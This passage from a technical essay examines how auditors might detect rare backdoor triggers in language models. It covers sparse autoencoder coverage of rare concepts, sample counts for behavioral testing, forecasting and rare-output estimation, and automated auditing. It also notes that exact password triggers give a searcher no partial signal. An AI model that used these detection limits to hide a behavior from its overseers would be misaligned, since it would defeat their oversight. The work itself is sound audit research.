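- If β is less than α, common concepts take a growing share of the latents, and the number of concepts grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents represents only 25 times as many concepts.

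For an auditor, however, the frequency of the rarest concept found matters more than the number of concepts found. Substituting the number of concepts into the frequency formula shows that this lowest frequency falls as 1/N^(1+β) when β is less than α, which is almost 1/N for β = 0.05.

The simulation in which 100 million latents found only 3 million features therefore looks less bad when judged by frequency. Feature frequencies fell with rank r as 1/r^1.5, so the 3-millionth feature occurred at most about twice in 10 billion tokens. That is about 50 times rarer than 1/N, so the 1/N rule would understate this dictionary's coverage of rare features. But with one latent per feature, the dictionary would have reached features almost 200 times rarer still.

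This also means the overlap of the three Claude curves doesn't rule out heavy use of latents on continuous concepts. Frequencies that fall as 1/r, with one latent per concept, would produce a floor near 1/N, but so would frequencies that fall faster, combined with a small β. If the trend continues, the two explanations give similar forecasts. A one-in-a-billion concept would need about 1 billion alive latents in the first case and, with β = 0.05, about 800 million in the second.

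The evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the firing rate fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. From this they suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these values would make α negative, and the number of concepts would then grow in proportion to N. These latents are also all fairly common, and splitting affects how often they fire, so the measurement is weak evidence about rare concepts.

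The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a β of roughly 0.05 and was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic because the strength of a concept usually varies too.

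If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. In one dictionary of 262,000 latents, every near-duplicate they investigated had a dead partner, so these pairs were not covering a manifold. SAEs they trained on an image model had many near-duplicates, but these may have been redundant copies. They leave the question open, but on balance, the evidence from language models suggests that a few continuous concepts do not take up most latents.

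### Scaling laws for reconstruction error

Researchers have measured reconstruction error far more often than they have counted concepts, and the error follows regular patterns called scaling laws. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula with the form

error = B/n^s + E

where n is the total number of latents. The values of B, s and E depend on K, the number of active latents per token. In the fitted formula, s = 0.017 + 0.042 ln K, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. At K = 50, s is about 0.18, and a tenfold increase in n removes about a third of the error that more latents can remove. The remaining term E is about 19% of the error from always predicting the average activation.

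The team had not expected E to be above zero, since an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct anything. They suggest it is above zero because activations contain components with little structure. In a test on pure random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small.

Estimating the frequencies of rare concepts from such a formula requires assumptions that may not hold. If each latent represented one concept, the removable error would be the sum of f·a² over all concepts without latents. An exponent of 0.18 would then mean that f·a² falls as 1/r^1.18. If all concepts also had the same size, a one-in-a-billion concept would need only about 40 million latents.

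However, the error also falls when latents refine concepts that the dictionary already has, and later work suggests that this refinement matters. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 for embeddings of scientific abstracts, again with higher values when more latents were active. In *The Geometric Wall* (2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent varied from layer to layer. In the larger model, curvature, a measure of how far the activations bend away from a flat surface, predicted 93% of this variation.

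Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the effects of curvature and dimension. Dimension largely determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature best predicted the error left at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. The exponent may therefore reflect the shape of common concepts as much as the frequencies of rare ones, and the estimate of 40 million latents is not a reliable guide to finding a trigger. The direct test on named concepts in Claude is better evidence, although it covers a much smaller range of sizes.

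Gao and colleagues also found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as much text. If the larger dictionary's rarest concepts are ten times as rare, each occurs less than half as often during training as the smaller dictionary's rarest concepts did. They note that this scaling cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no tokens to learn from.

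## How many occurrences it takes to learn one latent

Even an SAE with unlimited latents could miss a rare concept, because it has to learn the concept's direction from the tokens where the concept is present, and there may be too few of them. The number of occurrences needed, k, depends on how strong the concept is compared with the rest of the activation, how closely the latent must match the concept's direction, and how well training identifies the relevant tokens.

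### Averaging labeled occurrences

Suppose someone has marked every token on which the concept is present. After we subtract the average activation of ordinary text, each marked activation consists of the concept's arrow, of length a, plus the contributions of other concepts. Let the squared length of those other contributions be R·a² on average. When we average k marked activations, the concept's arrow stays the same. The other contributions partly cancel, and if they are unrelated from one occurrence to the next, their squared length falls to R·a²/k. The expected cosine similarity between the average and the true direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is then about

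1/√(1 + R/k)

If R is 9, the concept accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length. Reaching a similarity of 0.7 then takes about 9 occurrences, reaching 0.95 takes about 83, and reaching 0.99 takes about 443. If the activation consists of 100 equal contributions, R is 99 and all three numbers are 11 times as large.

Two latents may need to be quite similar before they represent the same concept. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of text and matched their latents. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both responded to comparative words. These are single examples, but they suggest that a similarity of 0.5, which takes only three occurrences to reach when R is 9, is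 not enough to show that a concept has been learned.

The formula also assumes that the contexts vary. If a trigger phrase always appears in the same kind of code, averaging does not remove the activity caused by the code, and the resulting direction partly represents that kind of code. Similarly, ten copies of one document provide little more information than one.

### Finding the occurrences without labels

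An SAE has no labels, so each latent learns from the tokens on which it happens to fire. Suppose a latent fires on every occurrence of the concept but also on unrelated tokens, so that it fires on m tokens for each occurrence. An average over all these tokens contains only 1/m of the concept's arrow. The extra tokens also make the other contributions cancel better, but this makes up for only part of the loss. The similarity becomes

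1/√(1 + mR/k)

so the latent needs m times as many occurrences as in the labeled case. The table applies this to the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE.

| R | Tokens fired on per occurrence (m) | Occurrences needed for a similarity of 0.95 (k) | Frequency floor k/T, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 83 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 833 | 21 |
| 99 | 1 | 916 | 23 |
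| 99 | 10 | 9,164 | 229 |

That SAE had about 15 million alive latents, so if the Claude rule applies to it, the latent limit is about 67 occurrences per billion tokens, or about 2,700 in the whole training text. The shortage of examples sets the higher minimum only in the last row. A phrase that occurs once per billion tokens, or about 40 times in this text, is too rare in every row.

Real training needs fewer occurrences than simple averaging would. A latent's decoder direction learns from the reconstruction error, which excludes what other latents already explain. If they explain 65% of the variance, R falls from 99 to about 34, and the labeled case takes about 315 occurrences instead of 916. As a latent moves toward the concept, it also fires more selectively, so m falls during training, but getting this process started is difficult.

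### What recovery theorems assume about rare elements

Mathematicians studied this problem, which they call dictionary learning, before anyone applied SAEs to language models. They assume that a true dictionary of P directions, or elements, generated the data, and ask how many samples are enough to recover it. The formulas below omit constant factors, so they show how the number of samples needed grows but don't give exact numbers.

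Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied the simplest version of the problem, with no noise, as many elements as dimensions, and the same probability of each element being present in a sample. An element must occur at least once to be recovered. Seeing all P elements takes enough samples for each to occur about log P times on average, which is about 7 times for 1,000 elements.

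The paper proves that the number of samples needed to determine the dictionary grows no faster than this when each element appears in about one sample in P. The bound holds because a wrong dictionary would have to mix true elements, and a mixture of two elements appears in more samples than either element does, so the true dictionary is the sparsest one that fits.

Spielman and colleagues prove that their efficient algorithm works with P² log² P samples, where P is the number of elements. For 1,000 elements, each present in one sample in 500, every element would occur about 95,000 times. They conjecture that the algorithm needs only about P log P samples, which would reduce this to about 14 occurrences.

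Language models store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) is closer to the case of an SAE because it allows more elements than dimensions, as well as noise. Each sample contains a fixed number of elements drawn uniformly at random, so again all elements are equally common. With D dimensions and P elements, about D·P³ samples are enough for the training objective to have a local minimum (a solution that small changes cannot improve) near the true dictionary. For 64 dimensions and 256 elements, that is about a billion samples, in which each element would occur at least 4 million times. The theorem does not provide an algorithm that reaches this minimum.

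Such large numbers probably come more from the method of proof than from what learning requires. In their comparison of earlier results, Gribonval and colleagues list an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that needs only about P log(DP) samples. With that many samples, the number of times each element occurs is roughly 10 times the number of elements active in a sample. However, that result assumes no noise, equal strengths and only about two active elements per sample at this size. With noise, the number of samples needed for an allowed error r grows as 1/r². The averaging formula implies the same growth, since halving a small error takes four times as many occurrences.

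Gribonval and colleagues also prove that a few outliers, samples unrelated to the true dictionary, do not remove the good local minimum. This is normally an advantage, but it can be a problem for an auditor. If the dictionary contains all the common concepts and has no spare elements, activations containing a rare trigger can count as outliers. Training could then settle close to a dictionary that lacks the trigger.

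Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a recovery result for an SAE training method. Their method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires at a chosen rate. They prove that a simplified version, with the offsets fixed in advance, learns every feature under several conditions:

- Each sample contains only a few features, and any two features seldom occur together.
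- Each feature is strong enough in a fair share of the samples that contain it.
- There are enough latents for at least one to start near each feature.
- The rarest feature is less common than the most common one by at most a factor of some power of log P.

Ordinary text is far from meeting the last condition. A concept present on 1% of tokens is 10 million times as common as a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens. For a billion features, log P is about 21, and 10 million is more than 21 to the fifth power. Chen and colleagues also have a version of the theorem for learning a single feature, which needs fewer latents but keeps the condition on frequency.

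The theorem greatly overestimates how many latents are needed. For an experiment with 384 features, three per sample, it would require about 400 million latents, but Chen and colleagues used 1,024. They attribute the gap to an interaction between latents that their proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains that feature, so the other latents can learn something else.

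None of these theorems covers a dictionary in which most elements are common and one is extremely rare. They support a minimum of a few occurrences and show that a guarantee may require far more, but they do not give a value of k for a trigger.

### Starting directions and rare updates

Researchers usually start an SAE's latents in random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept's direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the closest starting direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept.

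A rough calculation shows that this helps little. With 160 latents active per token, one of the settings in the study, the average latent fires on 1 token in 460. Suppose R is 99 and the other activity spreads evenly over all dimensions. The concept then raises the best latent's input by less than half of that input's normal variation between tokens. At first, that latent would fire on about 1 in 130 occurrences of the concept. If the concept occurred only 40 times in training, the latent would probably not fire on any of them unless it improved for some other reason. A phrase could start from a better position if its direction overlaps with those of its separate words, because latents for those words would already fire on it. Training might then leave the phrase represented by those latents.

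In Chen and colleagues' theory, a latent can learn a feature of frequency f if it fires somewhat more often than f, but no more often than roughly the lower of √f and D·f. For a one-in-a-billion phrase and D = 4,000 dimensions, the upper limit is about 4 firings per million tokens. An average latent in the Gemma dictionaries fires more than 500 times as often. The theory assumes that features have similar frequencies, so this extrapolation is only a rough guide.

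Rare concepts also affect few training updates. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens in batches of about 4,100, or roughly 122,000 updates. A phrase that occurs 40 times can directly influence at most 40 updates, and between those updates the latent continues to learn from every other token on which it fires. A phrase with a frequency of one in a billion tokens would have a 61% chance of never occurring in 500 million tokens.

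Most of the improvement in reconstruction may come before latents have moved far. After 5% of training, one of these SAEs explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, though most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. The team then trained SAEs whose directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These explained about 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored almost as well on an automated test of interpretability.

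Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get much of their performance by combining nearly random directions. However, their limit on how far directions could move still left room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a concept that was originally at right angles to it. When the team froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to between 43% and 58% in the same model layer. Latents therefore need to move for good reconstruction, but they do not need to match concepts closely.

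### Rules for dead latents

A latent that has learned a rare concept may look as if it has learned nothing. If it fires once per 10 million tokens on average, it has about a 37% chance of not firing in a given stretch of that length and being counted as dead under the 10-million-token rule. For that chance to fall to 1%, the latent has to fire about 4.6 times per 10 million tokens on average.

This matters most if training acts on the "dead" label. Many SAEs have an auxiliary loss whose purpose, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is to ensure that all latents fire. If it does this by fitting "dead" latents to the remaining error on current tokens, it could pull a latent away from a rare concept between occurrences. More training text would not solve the problem, because it would add examples of the concept without changing the rate at which the latent fires, so the latent would look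 dead just as often.

Analysis rules can also exclude rare latents. Korznikov and colleagues excluded latents that fired less than once per million tokens, a cutoff about 12 times as high as the floor of the largest Claude dictionary. The cutoff made little difference because only 0.1% of the latents in their fully trained SAEs were that rare.

### Tests with known features

Artificial data can separate a shortage of latents from other problems. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for every feature. About 20 features were active in each sample, and they set the SAEs to use the same number of latents for each sample.

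In one version, each feature appeared in 1 of every 160 samples. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Rarity did not cause these failures, since all the features were equally common. The results show that k depends heavily on the training method.

The other version had a long tail of rare features, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 samples down to about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If each SAE had learned features in order of frequency, the rarest feature learned would have occurred in about 1 in 1,100 samples for TopK and about 1 in 35 for the others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so an SAE's reconstruction score did not show how many features it had missed.

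Since there was a latent for every feature, a shortage of latents cannot explain why some features were not recovered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rare features are harder to learn even when latents are plentiful. However, packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions causes severe interference, and the advantage of TopK did not carry over to real language models, so the frequencies at which recovery stopped probably do not apply elsewhere.

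Chen and colleagues varied rarity more directly by making half of their 384 features less common than the other half. When all latents had the same target firing rate, recovery dropped sharply once the rarer features were less than 30% as common as the others. When groups of latents had different target rates, the SAE still recovered a good share of the rarer features even when they were less than 10% as common. Weak features were harder to learn than strong ones of the same frequency, and using several target rates did not clearly help the SAE learn the weak ones.

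Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main test cannot isolate the effect of rarity in this way, because its dictionaries have fewer latents than there are features.

### Real models with less training text

Researchers do not know a real model's true features, but they can check whether an SAE trained on less text learns the same latents as one trained on more. Ghosh and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the reference.

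| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The ReLU SAE uses the encoder and sparsity penalty described at the start. For both types of SAE, reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million tokens, but the share of matching latents was still rising at 50 million.

The study used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents. In 5 million tokens, a concept with frequency 1/N, where N is the number of latents, would occur about 300 times for the smaller dictionary and 76 times for the larger. A few hundred occurrences were therefore probably not enough for most BatchTopK latents to settle on the reference direction. This is only a loose estimate of k, because Ghosh and colleagues did not divide the latents by frequency. The reference is also only one possible dictionary,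 and a second SAE trained on all 500 million tokens might not fully match it.

### Differences between random seeds

Training on more text does not remove the effect of chance on which latents an SAE learns. For the main comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. By the same standard of 0.7, they shared 42% of their latents.

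A lack of examples cannot explain most of this difference. A concept with frequency 1/N would have occurred about 244,000 times in the training text. Even a latent that fired only once in the 10 million tokens used to measure firing rates would have fired about 800 times in a text of that length.

A latent's rarity only partly predicts whether another training run will find it. Paulo and Belrose compared one SAE with eight others. Its most common latents appeared in all eight, and its rarest appeared in none. Between these extremes, many latents missing from other runs fired more often than latents that all the runs shared. Barez and colleagues' summary that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable and rare ones vary is fair for the extremes, but an auditor could not tell from a concept's frequency alone whether another run would find it.

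Some latents that appeared in only one run of a pair were fairly specific. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation predicted its behavior well. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while adding latents reduced it. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, but TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, so SAEs that are more consistent may not be better at recovering true features.

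More training runs find more latents, but slowly. The share of latents found in only one run fell as the number of runs grew, but the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. Repeated training may therefore never produce a complete list of latents.

Some of the variation may arise because the data do not favor any one set of directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that rarely reappear tend to lie in the same small regions of activation space in every run, but each run divides these regions into different directions. In an artificial example, SAEs reliably recovered the region but not the individual features inside it. If a trigger's direction lies in such a region, k may have no definite value, because more occurrences would not determine which directions the latents take.

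The same study made dictionaries more consistent by pooling the latents that reappeared most often across runs and then briefly training the result, with no loss in reconstruction quality. This could be counterproductive for rare triggers, since such pooling would leave out a latent that only one run had found.

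## How many tests it takes to see a rare behavior once

An SAE may need hundreds of occurrences of a trigger to learn it, but a behavioral test can succeed on the first one. Let p be the chance that a test input contains the trigger, and q, as before, the chance that the model then shows the behavior and the test recognizes it. A single test reveals the behavior with probability pq and misses it with probability 1 − pq. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one sighting in n tests is

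1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

When pq is small, (1 − pq)ⁿ is very close to e^(−npq). A 95% chance of a sighting requires this to equal 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/(pq)

A behavior with pq of one in a million appears once per million tests on average. But a million tests have only a 63% chance of showing it at least once, because it appears several times in some sets of a million and not at all in others.

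| pq | Tests for a 50% chance | Tests for a 95% chance | Chance of a sighting in 1 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 3 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 1% |
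| 1 in 1 billion | 690 million | 3 billion | 0.1% |

The value of p depends on how rare the trigger is and how long the test is, since a longer input has more places where the phrase could occur.

A tester with a fixed number of model runs usually does better to try new inputs than to repeat old ones, even though p and q are interchangeable in the formula. If q is 0.5, ten runs on one input reveal the behavior with a probability of almost p, because the input either contains the trigger or does not. Ten runs on ten different inputs reveal it with a probability of about 5p. If q is 0.001, the two plans are almost equally good.

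### When every test is clean

If n tests show no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on pq, because a larger pq would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,300. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce 300 failures daily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. To show with 95% confidence that failures average less than one a day at that volume, a tester would need 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic.

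The rule limits the product pq but not q alone, so a model could still misbehave every time it sees a trigger that happened not to occur in the tests. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it at will, so its rarity in ordinary text offers no protection.

### Inputs, copies and judges

Both the count and the rule of three require independent tests. If 10,000 tests consist of 1,000 inputs repeated ten times each, there are only 1,000 chances to include the trigger. Inputs written from one template can have the same problem even when no two are identical.

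The tests also have to come from the right distribution, because small changes in wording can greatly change how often a behavior appears. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The rewrites were not meant to trick the models under test. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The formula above gives about 3 million tests for the original wording and about 15 for that rewrite.

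A judge that overlooks failures lowers q. When the behavior is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real failures. If pq is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, someone will have to check about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure the judge catches.

False alarms can also inflate the results of repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models and drew 10,000 answers to each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. These results suggest that q is often small but not zero. However, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless, so judge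 errors may account for some of the increase.

The same team also estimated q by importance sampling. They added a direction to the activations of a copy of the model to make it more likely to misbehave, then drew answers from that copy. They corrected for this change by weighting each answer. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as a hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

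This gain applies to inputs the tester already has. It makes a weak response to a known request easier to measure but does not make an unknown trigger more likely to appear in the tests. It also requires a direction associated with the behavior, so the tester has to know roughly what to look for.

### Forecasting from near misses

Tests can contain signs of a future failure even if every answer is harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these signs using each query's elicitation probability, r, which is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to the query shows the behavior. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest r, so the team tried to predict how high r would get among many more queries than they had tested.

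They converted each r to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The forecast for the highest score among n queries is the value of ψ at which the share equals 1/n. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, since the highest values of many different distributions behave this way.

−ln r shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −ln r is 20 for the one-in-100 query, so r is about 2 in a billion, and 10 for the one-in-1,000 query, so r is about 1 in 22,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly not see the behavior. If the pattern continues, −ln r is 5 for the one-in-10,000 query and 2.5 for the one-in-100,000 query, where r is about 8%.

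Probabilities as low as 2 in a billion are too small to measure with a practical number of samples. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model. That probability doesn't include answers that give the same information in different words.

In the main test, the team asked two Claude models and their base versions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the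 forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave false reassurance less often, with 34% of its forecasts too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

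These tests extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend six orders of magnitude, and the team had no true values to check it against.

A more serious problem for rare triggers is that the highest scores in the sample may come from a different kind of input than the failures in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts and makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of this type, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on this type, no way of extending the line can predict the failures.

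The forecast can also fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

To fix this, they trained the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret from users, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The training data included the rare, highly effective attacks that the small test sets usually lacked, so the result offers little help with a trigger nobody knows about.

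### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Unlike forecasting, which starts from a set of queries, low-probability estimation starts from an exact description of the input distribution. The goal is to estimate how often the model would produce a certain output, even if no sample has shown it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers.

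The researchers used eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. They counted the behavior as occurring when the model's top prediction for the next token was a chosen token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so the measured probabilities are rough.

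Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. In that many runs, plain sampling has a 48% chance of producing the most common of these outputs once and less than a 0.01% chance of producing the rarest.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on inputs. Both used gradients to guide their search, estimating how much a change in each input token would raise the model's score for the target output. The first method adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The second took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that only work together. Both then gave less weight to inputs that their search had made more common.

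The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which does not need an input that produces the target output. The simpler one measured how far the target's score fell below the top score on ordinary inputs and fitted a bell curve to the gap. The other recorded the model's final activations on about 65,000 inputs and split each into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target. This method works well only if the part and the remainder are independent.

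The table gives the average error on the team's measure, where 0 is perfect. An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would have an error of 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every output | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to score gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
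| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. One version of it uses a random walk, and its lead was clearest on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

The ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. Their measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark with a measure that accepts zeros. In their results, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it had found no input that produced them.

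They also introduced a method that divides a rare event into less rare steps. It starts with many activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies these, changes the copies at random, and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The random changes must keep the copies close to activations that real inputs could produce, which the method checks using a fitted distribution. Its estimates can be badly wrong if that distribution does not match the real one.

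When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. Recombined activations did better when underestimates counted much more, because that method tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures may find this acceptable, but it will also cause false alarms.

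Another approach is to calculate probabilities from a network's weights without running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this by tracking statistics such as the mean, spread and skew of the activity from layer to layer. The paper reports that this was the most accurate method when the probability being estimated was below one divided by the number of samples, and that plain sampling was the least accurate, worse even than always answering zero. The networks were simple and had random weights, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on a trained language model.

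These experiments show that an estimate can be useful even when the probability is well below what plain sampling can measure, at least when the tester can specify the inputs and the output exactly. None of them involved behavior as complex as writing sabotaged code.

### Automated auditors and guided search

A tester who wants to find a failure, but doesn't need to know how common it is, can search for it. An automated auditor is usually a language model that writes prompts, reads the answers and uses them to decide what to try next. If this makes each test g times as likely to reveal the behavior, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once falls to 3/(g·pq). A twentyfold gain would reduce 3 billion tests to 150 million. Finding the same behavior in a million tests would require a 3,000-fold gain.

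*AuditBench* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 language models with hidden behaviors that researchers had implanted. The agent did best with tools that used only the tested model's inputs and outputs, and the most effective of these used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior, so an auditor's record on one kind of hidden behavior may not carry over to another.

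Liu and colleagues measured the gain from guidance directly, though they searched a model's possible outputs to a fixed prompt, not its inputs. They had a small model continue a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Their method generates many continuations at once and pauses at intervals to group them. It copies continuations from small groups and drops some from large ones, while tracking how much probability each continuation represents.

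The best version, which based its groups first on the model's activations and later on a toxicity score, was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling at estimating the probability. It improved the chance of seeing the event at all by more. About 97% of runs with 14,336 continuations found at least one toxic story, whereas plain sampling with the same number would find one about 16% of the time.

The result depended on how good the guidance was. When the team grouped continuations at random, 91% of runs found nothing, which is slightly worse than plain sampling. Using the toxicity score from the start was also less efficient than plain sampling, probably because it is hard to tell from the first few words of a story whether it will become toxic.

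Jones and colleagues point out that search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and that it can miss others by exploring the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because the tests were not random draws from the inputs that users will send.

### Triggers that give no partial signal

Guidance helps when some failed tests come closer to success than others, which may not happen if the trigger is an exact password. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, as Wu and Hilton's models do. If the model's output changed slightly whenever one of the three tokens was right, a searcher could find them one at a time in at most about 145,000 tests. If nothing changed until all three were right, the searcher would have more than 100 trillion combinations to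 try, and each failed test would rule out only one of them.

Under those conditions, an automated auditor has no more information than a random guesser, except for its sense of which phrases a person might choose. Gradients would not help, because they would be about the same near the password as far from it. Forecasting would also fail, because the elicitation probabilities of ordinary queries would contain no information about the trigger. Sampling ordinary text could even be faster than searching, if the phrase occurs there once in a billion tokens.

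A trained network may not check a password this strictly. Part of the phrase, or a similar phrase, might slightly raise the chance of the behavior, and a good search could use that. The strength of that signal probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, especially on whether the training included near misses on which the model had to behave normally.

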